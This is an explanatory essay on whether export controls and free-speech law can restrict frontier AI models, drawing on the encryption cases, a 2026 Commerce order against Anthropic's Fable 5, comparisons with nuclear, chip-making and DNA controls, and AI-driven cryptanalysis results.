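The law treats AI models only in part as it treated encryption software. Around 2000, American judges held that the source code of encryption software is speech, and they would probably hold the same about the source code of an AI system. Nobody knows how they would treat model weights, which no human can read, or access to a hosted model, where the customer receives no code. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also raised a question that courts never had to answer in the encryption cases, which is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its model and reads the reply.

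### What the encryption cases held

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. It filled fewer than four printed pages and was partly a protest against the export rules, which covered encryption but not hash functions (functions that turn any input into a short fingerprint). Snuffle showed how to build a cipher around a hash function. When Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish it, officials said he needed a licence for the program, a plain-English version of it, and his academic paper. They dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

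In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The licence requirement was therefore a "prior restraint", a rule that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, which courts rarely allow. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, that the President had no deadline for deciding the cases officials passed on, and that no court could review a refusal. They did not rule out every restriction on encryption code.

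People often cite *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* as the case that made code speech, but it isn't a binding precedent. After the Justice Department asked for a rehearing, the Ninth Circuit's chief judge withdrew the opinion in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could hear the case again. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and that hearing never took place. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post, reports that a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of the remaining rules and assured the court that officials did not want researchers to e-mail them every time they changed an algorithm. The trial judge relied on those promises and dismissed the case in October 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional.

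That left the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) as the leading case on encryption. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, which the rules counted as an export. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores that most people can't read. They also said that courts should consider what a program does, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish it, but the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". The judges sent the case back to a lower court to consider the relaxed rules, without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

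The third case was about DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Film studios had won a court order barring the magazine *2600* from posting it. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, agreed that code can be speech. This includes object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, because experienced programmers can read it. But a program, unlike a recipe, can act at the click of a mouse without anyone having to understand it. The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and upheld the ban because the law restricted what the program did, not what it told a reader. Such a restriction has to pass only "intermediate scrutiny", which means it must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not burden much more speech than necessary. Laws that restrict speech because of its content face "strict scrutiny", which few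 survive.

AI that breaks into networks is more like DeCSS than Snuffle. Snuffle could not encrypt anything as Bernstein submitted it, because he had left out the hash function.

A newer case suggests that publishers of code may have to prove more than Bernstein did. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute code for 3D-printing guns to anyone who isn't a licensed gunmaker, as the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such code, challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The judges accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company had not given enough facts to show its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). In April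 the court refused to rehear the case.

### Are model weights speech?

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write training programs in languages such as Python, discuss them and teach them to students, whereas nobody writes weights by hand or discusses them number by number.

Mark and Scher, who work for AI safety organisations, compare weights to object code and claim that the judges in Bernstein's case refused to protect object code. The Ninth Circuit actually wrote in a footnote that it expressed no opinion on the matter, and the Second Circuit later held in its DeCSS ruling that object code can be speech. Another passage in the DeCSS ruling would have helped their argument more. The judges listed three audiences a programmer might address through code: another programmer, the program's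 user and the computer itself. They wrote that communication to the computer is "never protected", and weights are mainly for a computer to use.

The same ruling also supports the other side, because the judges called it "irrelevant" how easily people can understand a work. They said that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. A digital photograph, like a model's weights, is a list of numbers that nobody reads, and a program turns it into a picture. But a photographer has seen the picture, while a company that publishes weights doesn't know most of what people will get from them.

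Publishers of weights could make a stronger argument from their scientific use. The judges in Bernstein's case valued source code partly because other cryptographers could turn it into a working program and test it. Researchers similarly use published weights to check a developer's claims and study how the model works. But people can learn from almost anything, so this argument could also cover things that hardly anyone would call speech, such as mailing a virus sample to another biologist for study.

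Developers also decide how a model should behave, including its tone and what it refuses to do. In 2024 the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, and an AI developer could argue that its choices about a model's behavior are similar. That argument would protect the model's tone and refusals better than its skill at hacking, which is what a government would want to restrict.

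If a court protected weights as speech, it would probably follow the DeCSS ruling and focus on what the model can do. The government's interest in keeping a hacking tool from criminals is at least as strong as its interest in preventing people from copying DVDs, so a developer could persuade the court that weights are speech and still lose the case. Protection would matter most for procedure, because officials who required permission to publish would have to apply clear criteria, decide by a deadline and allow review by a court.

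### Which restrictions courts would probably uphold

Mark and Scher examine what would happen if the First Amendment did apply.

| Restriction | What the government would have to show |
|---|---|
| Making AI research secret | Publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage |
| Requiring approval for a release because of what the model's answers tell people | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule |
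| Requiring approval for a release without regard to content | An important interest that the rule substantially helps |

Secrecy would be the hardest to defend. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Mark and Scher doubt that judges would take predictions about AI as seriously as the known effects of a hydrogen bomb.

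They are more confident about approval schemes for publishing weights or offering access to a hosted model. They think courts would probably uphold these if the law set clear standards, required quick decisions, let developers go to court, and made the government justify each refusal. They consider an outright ban riskier. They rely partly on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that those organisations were about to attack the United States.

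Mark and Scher's prediction is plausible for a carefully written law, but it depends largely on whether judges think a safety test concerns content. An examiner who asks a model to explain how to exploit a flaw, and fails the model if it does, is judging a text by what it tells the reader. Mark and Scher admit that the line between rules that concern content and rules that don't is blurry. They also expect courts to require a new law from Congress before any agency runs such a scheme.

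The June order met none of these conditions. Congress had passed no new law, Lutnick's letter set no standard for lifting the restriction, and the export statute largely exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from ordinary court review. If access to a hosted model is speech, the order looks much like the licensing the judges rejected in Bernstein's case.

But answering a customer may not be speech, because Anthropic publishes no code when it does so. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a model, as speech they make with a tool, and people also have some right to receive information. In May 2025, though, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The government could not avoid the First Amendment problem just by pointing out that it had restricted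 only foreigners. The Ninth Circuit noted in its withdrawn opinion that cutting speakers off from a foreign audience restricts the speakers too.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use something. The department can write a general rule, as it tried to do for intrusion software in 2015. It can also notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. These letters can be confidential and take effect without public comment. Officials have used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

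Lutnick's letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power in the 2018 act to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is the regulation on foreign military intelligence. Both rest on the assumption that Anthropic was exporting something.

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The department said in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, so neither a brief look at an item nor potential access to it is necessarily enough. For example, a foreign visitor who walks past a machine in a factory has not received its design. The Harvard Law Review blog argues that Fable 5's users saw even less than such a visitor, since they received answers, not the model's weights, structure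 or source code. The government has a better case that a release occurs when Anthropic's foreign employees work directly with the weights.

The department's own advice supports the same conclusion. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on to treat remote use of cloud software as an export only if the technology or source code itself is transferred. All three were still on the department's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. That suggests its members thought the department lacked this power, though lawmakers sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

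The government could answer that access to a model amounts to a release because of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on millions of answers. The Harvard Law Review blog points out that the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, even though engineers can, with a lot of work, recover something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat a release. The comparison is imperfect, since distillation may recover more of what makes a product valuable. But distillation takes huge numbers of prompts, so it is a poor reason to treat every user as the recipient of an export.

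In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written the day before the letter became public, the law professor Rozenshtein is more favourable to the government's position and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". Rozenshtein argues that weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but that controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff because the weights never leave the company's servers. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use something already controlled. Since 2022 American rules have covered the know-how for developing intrusion software, so an answer explaining how to build some might qualify. Because the user plainly receives the answer, this approach avoids the dispute over what counts as a release.

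This theory does not fit the actual order well. The Harvard Law Review blog points out that Lutnick's letter named the two models but no particular outputs, and did not identify any controlled item that the outputs would help someone build. Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use is an export, and thinks a ban on all foreign access would need proof that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The theory would also make the free-speech problem worse, because the government would be restricting text because of its content.

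Some export lawyers are less troubled. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) calls the government's case "persuasive" because export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. Loveless thinks the cautious course is to stop the exports first and argue about the technical facts later. This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly, but it doesn't explain what technology a customer in Toronto receives by asking Fable 5 to repair a website. For ordinary users, the Harvard Law Review blog's reading fits the existing rules better.

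### Why a downloadable model can be harder to restrict

Export rules don't apply to published information and software, meaning anything that anyone can get and pass on. In the 1990s the government withheld this exclusion from encryption software, so Bernstein needed a licence for a program he wanted to give away. According to the Harvard Law Review blog, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed the exclusion for Fable 5 as widely distributed software. That seems doubtful, because anyone could use Fable 5 but nobody could get a copy.

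Open-weight models easily qualify for the exclusion. The Biden administration kept the exclusion for them in January 2025, when it created a control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the one at which European developers have to notify the European Commission. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so each release of a stronger open-weight model would have exempted more closed models.

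Lawyers have disagreed about the rule's status since the Trump administration moved to withdraw it in May 2025. The Harvard Law Review blog calls it rescinded, while Mayer Brown refers to a policy of not enforcing it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) also describes the licence requirement for weights as unenforced. Even if enforced, the rule would not have applied to Fable 5's customers, because they never received the weights.

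In late June 2026, a foreigner could download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b without anyone needing an American licence, but Anthropic needed one to let the same person ask Fable 5 a question. Fable 5 was much more capable, which explains some of the difference. But the law would have excluded published weights from control however capable the model was. This is odd, because a government worried about security would normally want stricter rules for a model that nobody can switch off.

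One reason for the exclusion is to protect the free exchange of information. Reddie adds that nobody can contain a model in practice once its weights are public. The government could still require a licence before weights are first published by removing the exclusion for them, as it once did for encryption. That would invite a new version of Bernstein's lawsuit, and Chinese developers such as Z.ai would remain free to publish.

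### What no court has decided

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June order on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. According to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane, the company dropped the case once Anthropic's models were available abroad again. The government's retreat left the legal question open, as it had in Bernstein's case.

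An untested legal theory can still change what companies do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised businesses to find out whether foreign employees could reach the models, even indirectly through other software. It also suggested preparing for similar controls on other companies' models.

Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's separate decision to exclude Anthropic as a supplier. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for public criticism (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). The next month, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national-security reasons (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither case was about export law or the legal status of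 model weights.

As of 5 December 2026, no court had decided whether model weights are speech, whether the government may require a licence to publish them, whether a prompt and its answer amount to an export, or whether a letter to one company can lawfully cut off every foreign user of a model. The Supreme Court has never ruled on when software counts as speech. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers all "communicative computer code" or only code with further signs of expressiveness. The Court had not agreed to hear the case when The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* reported the request. A ruling about gun files would not settle the status of weights, but it could determine how much a company that publishes them would have to prove.

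## Is encryption the right precedent for AI?

Encryption is a good precedent for AI models whose weights are already public, but a poor one for models that haven't been trained yet. Anyone can copy published weights, as anyone could copy the encryption program PGP, and people who can't get an American model can often get a Chinese one. But training an AI model can require a data centre, which Phil Zimmermann didn't need to write PGP. An AI model can also help someone break into a hospital's computers, whereas PGP protected messages. Where these differences matter, the controls on nuclear material, chip-making machines and synthetic DNA are better guides.

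### Five technologies compared

| | Encryption | Nuclear material | Advanced chip-making machines | Synthetic DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to produce | A programmer's time | Billions of dollars for a weapons programme | About $200 million each, after decades of research | Cents per letter | Over $100 million to train a model |
| Ease of copying | Instant and free | Impossible | Extremely hard | Easy for the sequence, harder for the molecule | Easy for the weights, hard for the training |
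| Producers | Thousands | About a dozen countries enrich uranium | One company | Scores of companies | Perhaps a dozen companies |
| Foreign substitutes | Many | Few, mostly under inspection | None that works as well | Many | Chinese models, some months behind |
| Attack or defence | Mostly defence | Almost entirely attack | Neither directly | Mostly research and medicine, but attack could outrun defence | Both |
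| Worst plausible harm | Police and spies miss a plot | Destroyed cities | A rival gains military strength | A pandemic | For hacking, long failures of essential services |

The figures are rough, and the last two rows are judgments.

A working cipher can fit on a few printed pages, and by 1996 programmers around the world had written more than a thousand encryption products. Officials feared missing plots because they couldn't read encrypted messages. Ransomware gangs do use strong encryption to lock their victims' files, but they have to first break in some other way.

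Nuclear material is at the other extreme. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons usually need a concentration of about 90 percent. Togelius, who opposes AI regulation, points out that a weapons programme takes billions of dollars and thousands of people, which makes it fairly easy to notice. Having one kilogram of the material doesn't help anyone make another. One bomb can destroy a city, and no city has a reliable defence against it.

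Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the newest model costs about twice the figure in the table. Governments restrict the machines because of what a rival could do with the chips, including training AI, even though the machines themselves can't hurt anybody.

Companies print DNA to order, mostly for medicine and research. A DNA sequence is just text, and scientists have published the sequences of many dangerous viruses. Turning DNA into a working virus still takes laboratory skill, but if somebody managed it, a new vaccine would take months to develop and longer to distribute.

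Frontier AI shares something with each of the others. Training is expensive and few companies can do it, but a fast home connection can transfer the finished weights in an hour or so. At hacking, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how fast people install security updates. The NotPetya attack did billions of dollars of damage in 2017 without AI, and a worse one could disable hospitals, banks or power grids for weeks. AI safety researchers fear bigger disasters, but mostly for reasons other than hacking.

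A leading model resembles an EUV machine until it is released, when it becomes more like PGP. The resemblance to PGP also grows over time, because training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year.

### Do technology controls always fail?

Efforts to control nuclear weapons partly succeeded, but secrecy failed. In 1940 American physicists began to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Two years later a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the subject had disappeared from American journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Spies supplied much of the design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no experience of weapons to design a bomb from public sources, and within three years they had a credible design.

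Controls on the material did much better. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine do. Scarce material is one reason, and another is that many countries that could build a bomb rely on an ally's weapons instead. The controls have also had serious leaks. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But no terrorist group is known to have obtained enough material for a bomb, although the basic design has been public for decades.

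Controls on chip-making machines have set back China's chip-making much more than its AI. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld a licence since 2019. Chinese factories used older machines to make chips several years behind the best, at higher cost. By 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly had an EUV prototype, but it had not yet produced a working chip. Chinese AI developers, however, trail by only months, partly because they could buy, rent or smuggle chips made elsewhere. Nobody knows how good their models would be if Chinese factories had EUV machines.

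So technology controls do not always fail. The record better supports Sherman's narrower claim, in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026), that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips for much the same reason, but they admit that a specialised model might be dangerous without needing much computing power, and this gap matters for hacking.

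Synthetic DNA falls between the two kinds of goods. Many suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, so they can catch some bad customers without inspecting private laboratories. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this screening by ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the pieces. Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it well. It also fails when customers print DNA themselves on a benchtop machine, much as a provider's safeguards fail when people run an open-weight model at home.

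### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. The method would not have stayed secret for long, and nobody could have rationed such ordinary materials. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today, and punishing them afterwards would not undo the destruction.

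Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been good or mixed, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually produce one unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve problems that need all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to do harm.

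Protecting the world from every such technology would take much stronger policing and global government. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when something looks wrong. He says this might have to be accepted if the world is vulnerable, but does not claim that it is. If it is, publishing everything is reckless, because nobody can take back a discovery.

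AI that can hack doesn't look like a black ball so far. The weights of GLM-5.3 have been public since August 2026, and the attacks since then have been costly but survivable. Software makers can repair flaws and victims can restore their files from backups, but nothing equivalent is possible after a nuclear explosion. A model that let an amateur make a pandemic virus would fit Bostrom's argument much better. It would be a mistake to apply the case for extreme measures against that model to one that finds bugs in browsers.

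The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson said he had seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computers, and warned that extreme cases make bad law. The lack of data is only weak reassurance about a disaster that has to happen just once. The warning about law applies more strongly to hacking, because there are plenty of ordinary cases to base a policy on.

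### Could chip controls lead to lasting tyranny?

Bostrom weighs surveillance against destruction. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj objects that strict controls on the world's computing power could also cause a disaster. Computing is so important, and enforcement would have to be so severe, that whoever ran the controls would hold enormous power. A leader could use that power to stay in office permanently, which thedavidsj thinks is especially likely while democracies are weakening, and the resulting society might be worse than no future at all.

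The essay also rejects the comparison with uranium. Inspectors can ensure that uranium goes only into power stations, so nobody has to watch the people who use the electricity. But AI chips have many legitimate uses. The blogger, who claims a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to block only the dangerous uses without intruding on the rest, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

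The comparison with electricity can also support the other side. Most people use AI as they use the power grid, through a company that owns the machines, so a government could inspect the data centres and leave the customers alone. But an AI company can usually read what its customers type, while a power company can't tell what its customers do with electricity. Inspections would therefore need firm limits on what officials could ask the AI company for.

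The strength of the essay's objection also depends on how strict the controls are. The essay accepts some export controls and customer checks, and checking a chip's location reveals little about what the chip is doing. The objection is far stronger against a worldwide system that decides who may compute what. Sastry and colleagues, who are more favorable to chip controls, also list concentration of power among the risks of these controls.

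Defenders of Plan A reply that leaving AI uncontrolled could also lead to tyranny, if one company or government built far stronger AI than everyone else. Under the plan, the United States and China would each be able to stop the other from cheating. That protects against one of them taking over, but it does less to protect people in other countries, or citizens whose own government turns against them.

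The essay's most useful argument is that people should weigh the danger of an AI catastrophe against the danger of tyranny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict controls would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5 percent to 3 percent but add a 1 percent chance of permanent tyranny. The controls would be worth having only if tyranny were less than twice as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody can measure the real probabilities, and the essay gives no estimates to support its view that the controls are probably the greater danger. The comparison is easier for hacking alone, because people can mostly recover from the harm, whereas a permanent tyranny is irreversible by definition.

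### Can AI break encryption itself?

Controls on AI might endanger encryption, but in 2026 AI itself also became a threat to some kinds of encryption. This complicates the position of people who defend both open AI and strong encryption.

Attackers can often get past a cipher without breaking its mathematics, by exploiting mistakes in the software around it. FREAK, for example, relied on browsers that wrongly accepted weak keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. Programmers can fix them with an update. A flaw in the mathematics is worse because it affects every program that uses the cipher, however carefully the code was written.

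Errors can also occur in a layer in between, where designers combine sound ciphers in an unsound way. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for such errors and found that eight published designs failed to do what their inventors had claimed. One was a digital "sealed envelope", meant to let a sender prove later what they had put inside, but it could be opened to show any message.

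Anthropic published its first results on the mathematics of cryptography in July. The more important was an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that NIST was considering as a standard. Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that experts had missed in two years of study. It took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, supervised by a researcher who was not a specialist in the field. The attack cut the work needed to find a key for the smallest test version from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, and ran in a few hours.

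HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, lost less security. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) puts it at no more than 108 bits instead of the intended 128, and perhaps as little as 81. Breaking even 81 bits would take a great deal of computation, but making up the loss with larger keys would have removed HAWK's attraction, which was its small keys. The designers withdrew it, according to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026).

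The second result, on AES, was much less alarming than it sounded. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study weaker versions with fewer. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack would still require the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which at a billion a second would take more than a million billion years. Aumasson thinks the model's failure to find anything better may be the more significant result.

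Matthew Green explains the difference between the two results in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Designers of ciphers like AES can make them as messy as they like, but public-key methods need a mathematical problem with a neat structure, so that only the owner of the secret key can solve it. People know only a few such problems, and too few experts have studied them to be sure that no good attack remains. According to Green, the attack on HAWK applied known tools more thoroughly and used no fundamentally new mathematics.

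That distinction matters because a large quantum computer, if anyone built one, would break RSA and elliptic curves, the main public-key methods. NIST has chosen replacements, called post-quantum standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) notes that one of them, ML-KEM, already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal and iMessage. ML-KEM's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

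On 30 November Anthropic published a way for a quantum computer to attack this kind of lattice. Its advance is that the work grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger. If one attack takes 2^n steps and another takes n^(log₂ n), doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the first from 2^256 to 2^512 and the second only from 2^64 to 2^81. The work in Anthropic's attack grows in the second way, but its exponent also contains a large factor that depends on the cipher's design. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a new panel of 21 outside cryptographers found that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. Older attacks are faster, but they are also hopelessly impractical. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic is still somewhat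 less confident about these standards in the long run.

Two days later, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the methods, and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also told operators of classified systems to remove several kinds of encryption, including some that websites commonly use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies endorsed a faster move to the post-quantum standards.

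*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders have worked out or heard. Bruce Schneier says a reliable source told him that P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet, was broken. But cryptographers call a method broken if any attack takes less work than expected. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 operations. An attack that took 2^100 would count as a break, but would still take 40 trillion years at a billion operations a second. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Outsiders can't tell whether the danger is practical or theoretical until somebody publishes the findings.

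### Secrecy or open research?

These results give supporters of restricted access a better argument than ordinary software bugs do. Mozilla can repair Firefox in days, but replacing a cipher across the internet takes years, as the export ciphers that survived until 2016 showed. A spy agency can also record encrypted messages now and read them once it has an attack, and no later update will protect those messages. If a non-specialist with $100,000 and the right model can find such an attack, there is good reason to let designers and defenders use the model first.

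The case for open research is that people trust a cipher only because many others have tried to break it. HAWK failed before anyone depended on it, which is what NIST's public competition is for. Green thinks AI has become good at finding such weaknesses at an unusually convenient time, because the world is still choosing its next public-key methods. CIRG wants AI companies to publish their failed attacks too, including what they tried and how much effort they spent, because surviving a serious attack is some reason to trust a cipher.

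Restricting American models would not keep the ability from everyone else either. Schneier's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports how five models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, performed on the 191 code-breaking tasks in *CryptanalysisBench* (2026). Each model broke at least 65 percent of the schemes with known practical weaknesses and at least six schemes with no known practical weaknesses. Some of the known attacks may have been in the models' training data, so the results are weaker evidence of their ability to find new ones. Still, GLM-5.2 is in the same broad range as the restricted Mythos 5.

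One possible compromise is to delay publication, as Anthropic has done. It told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published in July, and it showed the lattice results to cryptographers and the US government two weeks before releasing them. Such a delay gives people time to check a result and prepare. An attack on a widely used cipher would need a longer delay, and somebody would have to tell the public which methods to replace.

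The December announcements left that out. Soghoian fears that companies will rush to replace systems without knowing which are at risk, and cause failures. Silence also reveals information, as it did to Flyorov in 1942. Birch had noticed in October that cryptography was missing from OpenAI's list of 376 mathematical papers. In December Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which methods the NSA wanted removed and inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Foreign intelligence services can make the same inference, though most website owners can't.

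Stopping the research would be a much stronger step than delaying publication. Soghoian's post, updated on 7 December, cites a 6 December Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography. The agency had reportedly also proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any work that continues. In the early 1980s it settled for seeing academics' papers before publication and asked for few changes. A halt would stop the people most likely to report a weakness to those who could fix it. It would not remove the weaknesses, which the AI companies say "have always existed", or bind researchers in China. A first look would give early knowledge of each weakness to an agency whose job includes reading other countries' messages.
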